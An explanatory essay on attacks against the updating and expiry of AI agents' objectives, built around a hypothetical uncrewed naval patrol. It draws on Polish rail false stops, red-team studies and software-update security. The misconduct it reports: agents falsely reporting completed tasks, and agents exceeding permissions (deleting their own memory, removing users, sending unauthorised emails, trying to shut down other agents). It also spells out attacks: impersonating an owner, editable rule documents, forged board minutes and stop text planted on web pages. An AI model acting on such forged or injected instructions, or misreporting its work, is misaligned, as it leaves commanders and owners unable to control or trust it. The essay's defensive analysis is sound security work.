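# Attacks on the Update and Expiry of an AI Agent's Objectives

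## How an AI agent's objective is updated and allowed to expire

An AI agent is a software system that pursues an objective over many steps and chooses most of those steps itself. An agent that runs for a few minutes needs little more than a good first instruction, but if it runs for days, the facts behind that instruction may change. The person who gave the instruction then needs a way to update it.

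One safeguard is the *update order*, a message that changes, narrows, widens or withdraws the agent's objective. The other is the *expiry*, a set time after which the objective no longer authorises action. An authorised person can extend the objective before then by sending a new message, called a *reconfirmation*. If no valid reconfirmation arrives in time, the objective loses its authority, which is called a *lapse*. The agent's *lapse behaviour* is what it does next: stop, hold, return or continue a reduced task.

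The update and expiry safeguards both depend on messages. An enemy can forge an update order to give the agent a new objective, or block reconfirmations until its current one expires. An agent with a fixed objective and no receiver is immune to both attacks, but its commander cannot recall it.

### Stale objectives and goal drift

The safeguards address two faults that have different causes. A *stale objective* no longer matches what its author wants because events or policy have changed, though the agent may be working perfectly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article of July 2026, gives an example. A brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the formation that the commander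 approved as a target no longer exists. It is unclear whether the swarm may now search for the individual tanks, and whether the commander would answer for an unlawful strike if it did.

*Goal drift* occurs when an agent starts to pursue a different goal without an authorised order, although the commander's wishes have not changed. An agent ordered to inspect suspicious ships might, over a long run, come to treat the number of inspections as its goal and pick whichever ships are easiest to stop.

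Update orders and expiry are better safeguards against stale objectives than against drift. An update order fixes a stale objective directly, because the agent follows its orders and only the order is out of date. But an agent that has drifted from its old order may well drift from the new one. Expiry works somewhat better against drift because it ends the agent's authority on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. This works only if something outside the agent enforces the expiry, such as a simple controller on each vehicle that rejects commands given under an expired objective. Also, a commander who relies on the agent's own reports to decide whether to reconfirm its objective may renew a drifted agent without knowing it.

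The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy for AI in national security, defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Goal drift is a failure of steerability, and correcting a stale objective requires controllability. Neither definition limits how long an objective stays valid.

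### A 48-hour patrol

In a hypothetical case, an AI planner directs a group of uncrewed vessels for 48 hours, with orders to stop and inspect ships in a stretch of sea. The objective expires unless the commander ashore reconfirms it every 6 hours. Ceasefire talks are under way, and if they succeed, the commander will change the order to "observe only".

The case goes somewhat beyond what the US military says it does now, but not far beyond what it is planning for. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer on a planned "interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders. According to the report, a revised targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously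 select or strike targets.

A shorter expiry reduces how long an agent can pursue an outdated objective, but it requires more reconfirmations. An operation of length *L* with an expiry of *T* has *L*/*T* periods (rounded up), and the commander must get a reconfirmation through by the end of every period but the last. The 48-hour patrol, with its 6-hour expiry, has eight periods and needs seven reconfirmations. If an enemy blocks every message from the moment the ceasefire begins, the vessels go on inspecting ships for at most 6 hours, whereas without an expiry they could continue for the whole 48. An expiry of one hour would reduce this maximum to one hour, but the commander would then need 47 reconfirmations. If each has a 99 per cent chance of arriving in time, independently of the others, the probability that the patrol avoids a lapse is about 93 per cent with seven reconfirmations and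 about 62 per cent with 47. These figures apply only to chance failures, because a jammer can make many messages fail together, and independence is then the wrong assumption.

The 6-hour limit also depends on when the clock starts. It holds if each reconfirmation runs for 6 hours from signing. But if the 6 hours start at the old expiry time, a commander who reconfirms two hours early authorises eight hours of action based on what he or she knew at signing.

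### The rule in Directive 3000.09

US policy on autonomous weapons already contains something close to an expiry. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), weapons should complete their engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other limits consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". In a commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023) points out that the original 2012 directive mentioned only the timeframe, and that the revision added the geographic and other limits. He also notes that the revision softened the standard for testing and training, which were previously meant to "ensure" such behaviour and are now meant to "provide sufficient confidence" in it.

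In the terms used for the patrol, the timeframe is an expiry, the operator's input is a reconfirmation, and termination is the lapse behaviour. These terms fit only loosely, partly because the rule governs a single engagement, which may last minutes, whereas the planner's objective covers two days and many ships. Operator input also requires a working link, and without one the only option left is termination. The department has long recognised that enemies attack such links. Its 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), listed degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure. The 2023 text requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the possible consequences of unauthorised interference with the system. The rule itself does not specify how a weapon should verify that the "operator input" came from its operator.

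The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It would cover armed vessels, but might not cover a planner that runs on a server ashore and tells unarmed vessels where to go. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions fit in the directive's categories. In June 2026, the White House gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive, with a review every year after that, so the 2023 wording may soon change.

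### One order from issue to lapse

Suppose the ceasefire takes effect at hour 20 of the patrol. The commander last reconfirmed "stop and inspect" at hour 18, so it will expire at hour 24.

The commander issues an update order, which must state which planner it addresses, what the new objective is and when that objective expires. A *restrictive order*, such as "observe only", lets the agent do less, while a *permissive order*, such as an order to resume inspections, lets it do more. Even a routine-looking reconfirmation of "stop and inspect" is permissive, because it prolongs an authority that would otherwise end.

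The commander's equipment then signs the order. In an older method of proving where a message came from, both ends hold the same secret key. *Attacking authentication protocols* (Clark, 1996) notes that anyone who holds the shared key can create messages as well as read them. If every vessel carried the key, an enemy who captured one vessel and extracted the key could command the rest. A *digital signature* avoids this by using two mathematically linked keys. The commander keeps the private key, which produces the signature. Every vessel can carry the public key, which can check a signature but not make one. If anyone changes even one character of the order after it is signed, the check fails. A successful check provides *authentication*, which is proof that the message came from the holder of a given key and that nobody altered it. Authentication does not establish that the key holder was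 entitled to give this order, or that the order is recent.

The signed order travels to the planner by radio, satellite or relay. This link gives an outsider the best chance to interfere, and the attacker positioned on it is described more fully below.

When an order arrives, the planner's software checks the signature, then whether the key-holder may give this kind of order to this planner, and then the order's *freshness*, meaning proof that the message is current and not a copy of an old one. A separate freshness check is needed because a copied message still has a valid signature. Anderson's *Security Engineering* describes car thieves in the 1990s who recorded the signal that locked a car and played it back after the owner had left, without needing to understand the code. Resending a genuine old message so that the receiver obeys it again is called a *replay*, and engineers have three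 common tools against it. A *counter* is a number that goes up with every order, so the planner can reject any order whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. A *timestamp* records when the commander signed, and the planner rejects any order that is too old by its own clock. A *nonce* is a random value used only once. The planner sends it out and the commander's equipment includes it in the signed reply, so a recording of an earlier reply contains the wrong value. Each tool can fail in its own way; a timestamp, for example, can fail if someone tampers with the clock.

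If the order passes, the planner acts on it and the old objective stops applying immediately. Some tasks will be half done, with one vessel perhaps alongside a cargo ship and another in pursuit, so the order or the standing rules must specify what happens to them. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls the set of actions that a weapon's software may execute without fresh human input its "permission state". He argues that this set should shrink immediately when the grounds for it no longer hold and grow back only slowly. He writes mainly about degraded sensors and links, but the same asymmetry applies to orders. Obeying "observe only" a minute too early means a missed inspection, which is less serious than the ceasefire violation that could result from obeying "stop and inspect" too early.

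The "observe only" objective also has an expiry. If the commander keeps the old expiry time, hour 24, and no reconfirmation arrives by then, the objective lapses and the planner switches to its lapse behaviour. Its designers have to choose that behaviour knowing that jamming may block the reconfirmation. One error they can rule out in advance is letting the planner return to its previous objective when the latest one lapses. Here, that would send the vessels back to stopping ships four hours into a ceasefire because a message failed to arrive.

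### The network attacker

Security researchers test such procedures against a standard hypothetical attacker, which goes back to Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*. Virtually all later work on the analysis of security protocols has used this attacker, according to the textbook section *The Dolev-Yao model*. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* defines the attacker's powers and limits. Every message between honest parties passes through the attacker, who can read, alter, redirect, drop, delay or copy it, and can also insert new messages. The attacker can decrypt only with the right key, and can compose messages only from keys and messages already in hand. An attacker without the commander's private key therefore cannot sign an order.

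This opponent is stronger than most real ones, since few enemies control every path between a headquarters and a ship, so a procedure that withstands it should also withstand weaker opponents. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, adds that the attacker may even be a legitimate user of the network. For the patrol, this could be a supply officer with his own valid key, so the planner must check what a key-holder may order as well as whether the signature is valid. The model also makes the defender's task easier by assuming that the cryptography is perfect and that the attacker does not already hold the commander's key.

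Paulson also concludes that, because the attacker can delete messages, nobody can prove that a protocol will run to completion, only that whatever does happen is safe. As long as the keys are safe, a sound design can guarantee that the patrol's planner never accepts a forged order, but no design can guarantee that the ceasefire order arrives. Expiry partly makes up for this, because the old authority ends within a known time if no message arrives. But it also lets an attacker who can only block messages end that authority.

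### What the attacker may want

In the patrol an attacker could pursue four aims, and the harm falls on different people in each case.

| Aim | What happens on the patrol | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute an objective | The planner accepts a false order. A permissive one sends vessels to stop ships during the ceasefire; a restrictive one ends inspections while the fighting goes on. | Permissive: crews of the ships, and the commander's state, which appears to have broken the ceasefire. Restrictive: the commander's forces and whoever the inspections protect. |
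| Keep an old objective alive | The ceasefire order never arrives, and the vessels go on inspecting ships until the objective expires, or for longer if the attacker can also defeat the expiry. | Crews of the ships, and both parties to the ceasefire. |
| Force a lapse | No reconfirmation arrives, and the vessels turn to their lapse behaviour in the middle of the operation. | The commander's forces and whoever the inspections protect; other shipping too, if idle vessels become a hazard. |
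| Capture the power to issue orders | The attacker signs orders that pass every check, and can bring about any of the other outcomes at will. | Potentially everyone in the area, including a commander who can no longer correct the planner. |

Parties other than the opposing navy could also be the attacker. A faction that wants the ceasefire to fail would gain from keeping "stop and inspect" in force, while a smuggler would need it to lapse for only an hour or two. The fourth aim is closest to a danger that the White House memorandum singles out. The memorandum requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

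A defence against one of an attacker's aims can make another easier to achieve. A longer expiry gives the commander more time to get a reconfirmation past a jammer, but it also gives the agent more time to do damage if an attacker blocks a ceasefire order. Requiring several people to sign each order makes it harder for an attacker to gain the power to issue orders, but it also gives the attacker more people to delay when a reconfirmation is due.

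## Forged orders

An order is easiest to forge when the receiver never checks who sent it. Some safety systems, such as the emergency stop on Polish railways, work this way by design.

### False stops on Polish railways

Trains in Poland carry a radio that applies the emergency brake when it receives a "radio-stop" signal. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone sent this signal without authorization near Szczecin, in north-west Poland. More than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30 and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to a railway spokesperson quoted in CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. The sender reportedly also broadcast the Russian national anthem and parts of a speech by Vladimir Putin.

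The sender did not have to break into any computer, although the press called this a cyberattack. The radio system has no encryption or authentication for stop commands, according to a Wired report excerpted by Super Punch (2023) in *The "cyberattack" on Poland's railway "doesn't seem to have involved any cyber at all"*. A train in range therefore brakes for a forged stop as it would for a real one.

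More false stops followed within days. Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, on suspicion of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning, as reported in Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). On 29 August, false signals stopped another 25 passenger trains in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. Polish intelligence services investigated a possible Russian connection, while a cybersecurity website cited by Notes from Poland said a prank was more likely.

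Officials and experts disagree about how dangerous this is. Piotr Combik, of an association of Polish security officers, said in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that the signal can only make a train brake, not derail it or change its route. Ireneusz Merchel, the head of the rail operator, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher and the driver contact each other at once to check whether the alarm really came from that area, and if it did not, the trains move on within minutes. But the danger also depends on where a train stops. In April 2025, Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) caught a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for over a year. He had created a risk of a large-scale disaster, according to the ABW's *Mężczyzna,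 który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*.

### Why designers leave a stop command open

A stop command is useful only if the person who sees the danger can send it. If every sender needed a key, a railway worker whose key was lost, expired or faulty might be unable to stop a train heading for a blocked line. The designers of older rail systems also assumed that a stopped train was a safe train. A security architect quoted by Industrial Cyber said the designers had not planned for someone deliberately stopping trains on a large scale.

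Poland's Supreme Audit Office reported in 2018 that the stop signal had prevented 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017. In the same period the rail operator recorded 1,873 unauthorised uses, or about 32 for every accident prevented. Suppose that authentication would have blocked all the unauthorised uses, but also a fraction *q* of the genuine ones, because the sender had no working key. It would then have let 58*q* accidents happen. If an accident does harm *H* and a false stop does harm *c*, leaving the signal unauthenticated is better when 58*qH* is greater than 1,873*c*, or when *H*/*c* exceeds about 32/*q*. With *q* at 5 per cent, an accident would have to be about 650 times as harmful as a false stop. A collision between trains probably is that much more harmful than a delay of a few minutes.

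By the same calculation, authentication is better for the 48-hour patrol. Only a few people need to be able to stop the whole operation, and the commander can give each of them a key and test it beforehand, so *q* is small. A false stop also does more harm, because it ends inspections while the fighting goes on. A much narrower open signal may still be justified, one that lets the crew of a nearby ship make a single vessel hold its position to avoid a collision. The hold should expire after a few minutes, because if the vessel needed a signed order to move again, a smuggler could forge one hold, jam the link and keep the vessel where it was.

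Adding authentication to a system already in use is slow and expensive. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, Merchel estimated that replacing Poland's analogue radios would cost about 200 million zlotys, with most of the burden falling on the train companies. Seventeen months after the Szczecin incident, Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that the operator was replacing 500 old radio sets and planned to study a stop signal that would be harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The full remedy is a digital radio network, which should make unauthorised use impossible. At the time, the network covered about 1,600 kilometres of line, and the project under way was to cover about 13,800. The ministry could give no completion date because the operator and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule.

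Combik told Industrial Cyber that a train also brakes when it loses its connection to the digital network, and that a single control point serves far more trains than one false radio-stop signal can reach. An attacker who could no longer forge a stop signal might therefore block the connection instead, and stop more trains than before.

### An impostor in a new channel

Agents built on language models can receive orders as ordinary written messages, and may judge for themselves who sent them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They set up six agents, each running continuously on its own virtual machine with storage, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus. Every agent had an owner, who configured it and kept administrative control. For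 two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches. They wanted to establish which failures were possible, so one example of each was enough, and they did not estimate how often each would occur. Several of them tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

That case involved an agent called Ash. Discord users can change their display names, but each account also has a permanent ID. A researcher who was not Ash's owner took the owner's display name and asked for privileged actions. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the ID was not the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation, including its refusal. Ash relied on the display name and the tone of the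 messages and accepted the impostor as its owner. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The impostor was also able to rename the agent and reassign administrative access.

The account ID that exposed the impostor in the old channel was also available in the new one, but Ash was not required to check it. An ordinary program that compared each sender's account ID with the owner's before passing on a message would have done so in both channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but consider this a partial remedy that depends on the platform. In their view, any agent that relies on the identity a sender presents, without cryptographic or multi-factor proof, remains vulnerable to this attack.

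Two other agents in the study, Doug and Mira, rightly rejected an impostor, but on poor grounds. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their real owner and alleging that someone had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to believe it, then asked the owner's Discord account for confirmation and treated the reply as conclusive. If the story had been true, the thief who controlled the account would have given the same reply. The agents also turned down every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to regain control. A commander needs a second way to reach the agent, arranged before the operation, that does not depend on the first.

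### Stopping an agent with text on a web page

An agent can encounter a stop order that nobody addressed to it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests whether website operators can defend themselves against malicious agents by placing text on a page that makes the agents stop. Its benchmark, KillBench, has 550 prompts that give an agent a harmful task, such as collecting personal data or writing divisive posts. The researchers put a stop text on the second page the agent visited and recorded whether it halted immediately, halted later or carried on to the end. They also ran 250 harmless tasks with the same texts.

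Some agents refuse a harmful task before they reach the text. Counting those refusals as successes or failures of the text would be misleading, so the main measure, the halt rate, covers only the runs in which the agent reached it. If 40 of 100 agents refuse before reaching the text and 30 of the other 60 stop as soon as they encounter it, the halt rate is 50 per cent.

The team compared four kinds of text. The first was a direct command to stop, and the second was a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws. The third was a "learned" text, which an automated search produced to convince the model that its task was illegitimate. The fourth was a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to trigger refusals.

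| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted at once, all models (% of runs that reached the text) | Harmful runs halted at once, GPT-5.2 (% of all runs) | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.66 |
| Learned text | 47.1 | 49.96 | 22.00 |
| Direct command | 46.3 | 52.90 | 0.80 |
| Legal notice | 22.6 | 31.88 | 1.60 |
| Optimised string | 3.7 | 6.12 | 48.39 |

Halt rates varied widely between models. Across all four texts, the mean was 46.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 8.9 per cent for Gemma4. The highest single rate, 98.11 per cent, came from the learned text used against Grok-4.3 in a version of the agent that also processes images. A model with its safety training removed still stopped in 36 per cent of runs for the direct command and 39 per cent for the learned text, so obedience to such text does not depend entirely on that training.

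The agent completed 78.66 per cent of the harmless tasks without any stop text, 22.00 per cent with the learned text, and almost none with the direct command. Lee and colleagues express the trade-off as a "cost per kill", the fall in completed harmless tasks divided by the share of harmful runs halted. This is (78.66 − 22.00) / 49.96, or about 1.13, for the learned text and 1.47 for the direct command. The researchers call the direct command and the legal notice a denial of service because they almost always stop legitimate agents.

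This implies that if a legitimate agent obeys a stop signal without authentication, an enemy can stop it too. Lee and colleagues placed their texts as defenders, but the agent could not tell who had written them or why. If the patrol's planner reads port notices or shipping websites, an enemy may be able to halt the patrol by adding text to one of those pages. The enemy can use an unreliable method, since a text that fails on most days can still interrupt the patrol on another day, but a commander who wants to recall the vessels needs the stop to work the first time.

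These figures do not directly measure the risk to the patrol. The benchmark covers only web agents, the team ran each combination of agent and text once, and the harmless tasks used a single model. The team also ensured that every agent reaching the second page saw the text. In practice, an agent might never visit the page or might remove the text when processing the page, so the halt rates are upper limits for these four texts.

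### What signatures leave open

Digital signatures would have stopped both the Szczecin broadcast and the Discord impostor if the receivers had ignored every unsigned order. Neither sender had a private key, and a familiar name or confident tone does not affect a signature check. Replayed orders and orders signed with a stolen key would still pass.

A planner that uses a language model can still be attacked when the keys are safe and every order is fresh. An ordinary program can verify the signature on "observe only" and pass the order to the model, where it enters the *context window*, the text the model uses to work out what to do next. Emails, documents and sensor reports enter the same window. An enemy can hide an instruction in any of them, a method known as *prompt injection*, and so change what the planner pursues without touching the signed channel. The stop texts in KillBench worked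 this way, and a signature check on the commander's orders would not have prevented them.

Shapira and colleagues consider this weakness structural because a model processes both instructions and data as *tokens*, the small units into which it divides text. They conclude that a model cannot reliably authenticate an instruction by reading it. Marking the commander's order "verified" does not solve the problem, because an enemy can write the same word in an email.

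Models do reject some forgeries. In one series of tests, an agent in the study refused more than 14 variations of a request supported by false claims of special authority. But many of the requests in that series were plainly harmful, so the agent could refuse them because of their content. A forged instruction to move the patrol a few miles north contains nothing suspicious, and the planner could reject it only by finding out where it came from.

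Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server, a document of rules that the researcher could keep editing. Ash kept a link to it in its memory. When the researcher later added new rules, Ash followed them. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. Ash had accepted the document once, while it was harmless, and did not check it again when the contents changed. Signing the document's contents would have helped, unlike signing the link, because any later edit would have made the signature invalid.

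### The forged board papers

A test at the Wall Street Journal produced a clear case of forged documents changing an agent's objective. Anthropic had supplied an agent called Claudius, based on its Claude model, to run a vending machine in the newsroom. Claudius ordered the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, with instructions to generate a profit. The reporter Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine herself and could read the agents' private chat, describes the test first-hand in an article carried by To Vima. The AI Incident Database dates the original report to 18 December 2025.

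In the first version of the test, a journalist made up a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius reduced every price to zero. Anthropic then switched to a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a "CEO" to supervise Claudius. This worked for a while, and Claudius refused requests for discounts.

Another journalist, Katherine Long, then gave Claudius a document that purported to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the staff. She added false minutes of a board meeting in which the board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily halted all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, who accepted the news after some discussion, and everything in the machine became free again.

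The two supposed board decisions let Claudius give away the stock, although both look restrictive, since one suspends a power and the other suspends sales. An order that restricts a supervisor can give the supervised agent more freedom, so the receiver has to classify an order by what the whole system is allowed to do afterwards. On the patrol, "suspend the controller's checks until further notice" ought to require at least as much proof as an order to resume inspections, even though it restricts the controller.

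Seymour was also a poor safeguard because it was another language model, and the same documents could persuade it. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which built the system, suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window had filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals and limits. Anthropic added that the model had fewer safeguards than the models it provides to customers. Better models may be harder to fool, but neither explanation includes a way the system could have checked whether the board had met.

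### Keeping the objective outside the model

The remedy is to store the authoritative objective where the model cannot change it. The controller, a small conventional program that enforces expiry, can also hold the record of the current objective. Only an order that passes the signature, permission and freshness checks can alter this record. The model can read the record and use it to plan, but it must send each proposed action to the controller, which carries out the action only if the record allows it.

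For the patrol, the record under "observe only" might allow vessels to move within a stated area, film and report until hour 24. It would not allow them to order a ship to stop or to send a boarding party. Suppose the planner then reads a forged email saying that the ceasefire has collapsed and inspections must resume. The email may change the model's aim and lead it to propose stopping a cargo ship. The controller refuses because the email has not changed the record, which does not permit this.

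The arrangement works only if the agent cannot act without going through the controller. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents had no restrictions on their tools and could edit their own operating instructions, so anyone who persuaded an agent could also change its rules. One agent, Jarvis, refused to alter stored emails directly when a researcher pressed it to, even though it shared storage with the email server. But that refusal depended on the model's judgement, and another model, or the same one on another day, might have complied.

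Neither research study tested a controller of this kind. Lee and colleagues list tool-use filtering and signed access points among the methods KillBench does not measure, and they describe stop texts as a stopgap until websites and agents have an authenticated channel. The recorded failures still give some idea of what a controller would catch. A controller that blocked Ash from deleting configuration files or removing members would have prevented much of the damage Ash did. At the vending machine, a minimum price enforced outside the model would have kept the stock from becoming free regardless of what Claudius concluded about the board.

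A controller that checked only the type of action would have missed other failures, because reading and sending email were part of the agents' ordinary work. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, and Jarvis, which had refused to reveal a social security number in an email, disclosed it when asked for the whole message. To catch these disclosures, the controller would also need to check what information was leaving and who would receive it. The patrol has the same difficulty with "inspect suspicious ships". A program can check the area, the time and the type of ship, but the model must still judge whether a ship is suspicious, and an enemy can influence that judgement with false reports. The commander can have the controller limit the number of inspections or require human approval for each one, but this slows the work and adds messages to a link that the enemy may be jamming.

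A controller of this kind also cannot make a model act. If a forged text persuades the planner that its work is finished, the planner stops proposing actions, and the controller has nothing to refuse. KillBench suggests that this is a serious weakness, since a single command on a page stopped a legitimate agent from completing nearly all of its tasks. To detect such a halt, the commander needs a separate measure of progress, such as the vessels' positions and the number of ships observed. The planner's reports are not enough, because in several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted them. If progress stops, the controller can alert the commander or hand the vessels to a simpler program that follows a fixed patrol route and reads no outside text.

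## Replayed orders, withheld orders and false clocks

A controller outside the model can hold the planner to the recorded objective, but the record may be out of date. An attacker without the commander's key may still be able to replay an old order or withhold a new one. In either case, every order that reaches the planner has a genuine signature.

Engineers who distribute software have the same problem. An attacker can offer a computer an old version of a program, which still has its maker's valid signature but may contain a flaw since repaired. The Update Framework is a specification for update systems that resist such attacks. Work on it began in late 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular package managers, the programs that install software on Linux computers. Under the specification, every signed file that describes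 an update has an expiry date and a version number that rises with each new version. A computer must not replace a file with a lower-numbered one, and must not trust a file that has expired. The patrol's orders need both a version number and an expiry date, because each prevents an attack that the other does not.

### Order 12 and order 13

On the 48-hour patrol, order 12 is the hour-18 reconfirmation of "stop and inspect", and order 13 is the hour-20 ceasefire order, "observe only". Both expire at hour 24.

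Suppose order 13 arrives, and at hour 21 an attacker resends a recording of order 12. The recording has a valid signature and three hours left before it expires, so it passes both of those checks. The planner rejects it only because its number is lower than that of order 13, which the planner has already accepted. Software engineers call this use of a replay a *rollback attack*, because it returns the receiver to an earlier state. Without the number check, the vessels would resume inspections an hour into the ceasefire and could continue for three hours.

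The check works only if the planner remembers the last number. A planner that crashes and restarts with an empty memory would accept order 12 as new. The Update Framework therefore requires the receiving computer to write each accepted file to storage that survives a loss of power. A spare planner that takes over from a damaged one needs the number too.

Now suppose the attacker withholds order 13. This is a freeze attack, and the version number does not help because 12 is the highest number the planner has seen. The attacker needs no key and does not have to send anything. Order 12 expires at hour 24, which limits the harm to four hours of inspections during the ceasefire. In general, if an order expires at time *E* and the commander replaces it at time *t*, a freeze can prolong the old order by at most *E* − *t*. The specification gives the same limit for software. An attacker who controls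 the server can withhold new files only until the latest file the computer has received expires.

If orders last six hours from signing, anywhere from zero to six hours can remain when events change. The average is three hours if the commander always reconfirms at the last moment and events are equally likely to change at any time. A cautious commander might reconfirm two hours early to allow for a poor link. Two to six hours would then remain, with an average of four, so this precaution against lapses makes the average freeze a third longer.

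The limit also depends on each order stating a fixed end, such as "hour 24". Suppose order 12 instead allowed inspections "for six hours from receipt". An attacker could intercept it at hour 18, withhold order 13 as well, and deliver order 12 at hour 22. The vessels would then inspect ships until hour 28, although the commander meant their authority to end at hour 24. The Update Framework avoids this problem because each expiry is a date and time in Coordinated Universal Time.

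### Noticing a freeze sooner

Four hours of inspections could wreck a ceasefire. The software specification describes a way to detect sooner that something is missing, without the extra reconfirmations that a shorter expiry would need. An automated process frequently signs a small file, called the *timestamp*, which identifies the latest version of everything else.

Every ten minutes, a server at headquarters could sign a statement, valid for 15 minutes, that gives the number of the patrol's latest order. The number would be 12 until hour 20 and 13 from then on. If the attacker let the new statements through, the planner would learn that it was missing an order. If the attacker blocked them, the last valid statement would expire within 15 minutes. The server's key could sign these statements but not orders, so a thief could not use it to forge an order.

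The designers still have to decide how the planner should respond, which The Update Framework leaves to each application. If the planner suspends inspections when the statements stop, the longest freeze falls from four hours to 15 minutes. But an enemy could then interrupt the patrol by jamming the link for only about 15 minutes. A milder rule would suspend inspections only when a statement refers to an order that has not arrived. That would catch accidental losses, but an attacker could defeat it by blocking the statements along with the order.

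No check can guarantee delivery, so the specification guarantees only that a computer will detect that it cannot update. The Update Framework's overview, *Security*, states the underlying principle that trust should expire if nobody renews it.

### Inflated numbers and mismatched parts

An attacker can also misuse the version number. Suppose someone briefly gains use of the commander's key and signs an order numbered 9,999,999. The commander discovers the theft, replaces the key and issues order 14, which the planner rejects as old. In software this is called a *fast-forward attack*, and it can keep blocking updates after the stolen key has been replaced. The Update Framework deals with this by deleting the stored timestamp and related records whenever their keys change, which removes the inflated numbers too. The patrol's planner could start a new count for each new key. It would also have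 to reject everything signed with the old key, or the attacker could replay old orders once the count restarts.

A stricter rule would accept only the next number in sequence, so that order 9,999,999 could never follow order 12. The specification uses this rule for the file that lists the trusted keys, and a computer that has missed several versions must fetch each one in turn. The rule would do more harm than good for the patrol's orders. If jamming destroyed order 13, the planner could not use order 14 until someone delivered order 13. Each order replaces the previous one completely, so the planner loses nothing by skipping one.

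Orders sent in several parts are also open to a *mix-and-match attack*, in which an attacker delivers some of the new parts and withholds others. Suppose one signed file contains the patrol's objective and another its area. At the ceasefire, the commander changes the objective to "observe only" and extends the area to the other side's coastal waters, where observation is allowed but inspections would break the agreement. An attacker delivers the new area and withholds the new objective. The vessels then stop ships in coastal waters, a combination of objective and area that the commander never authorised. Both files are genuine and unexpired, and the planner has seen no newer version of either.

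The defence is a signed list of every file's current version number, which The Update Framework calls a *snapshot*. The computer checks each file against the snapshot and rejects any that does not match. It also rejects a new snapshot that omits a file from the previous one or gives a file a lower version number. On the patrol, the planner would adopt the new area only together with the new objective. A short order does not need a snapshot, because the commander can put the objective, the area and the expiry in one message under one signature. A snapshot becomes useful when different people sign different parts of the order, for example when a legal adviser maintains a list of ships that the patrol must not stop.

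### Repeating a single action

Resending order 13 while it is in force has no effect because the planner is already observing. But resending an order for a single action can repeat that action. If the commander approves one boarding of a cargo ship, a second copy of the approval could cause a second boarding, even if the copy is only minutes old.

In *AIP* (March 2026), Prakash relies on short token lifetimes to limit such copies. The paper proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which an AI agent carries a signed token that states who authorised it, what it may do and when the permission ends. An agent that passes work to another adds a signed block, which can narrow the permission but not widen it. Prakash prefers tokens that last under an hour to a system for revoking them.

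In the tests, the software rejected all 100 attempts to use a token one minute after it had expired. Prakash states that the token alone does not prevent someone from replaying a copy before it expires, and relies on the encrypted connection and nonces to prevent this. Checking a simple token took only 0.049 milliseconds in the faster of two versions of the software. All the tests ran on one computer, so the issuing and checking software presumably read the same clock. The tests therefore don't show whether expiry works when two clocks disagree.

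A common way to close the remaining window is a single-use token, which the receiver marks as used and will not accept again. Xu, Fan and colleagues explain in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (August 2026) why this can fail with AI agents. Suppose that a user approves one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement never reaches the agent. The agent cannot tell whether the money moved, so it requests the transfer again. The system issues a new token, which the receiver accepts because it has not been used, and a second $500 leaves the account under the same approval.

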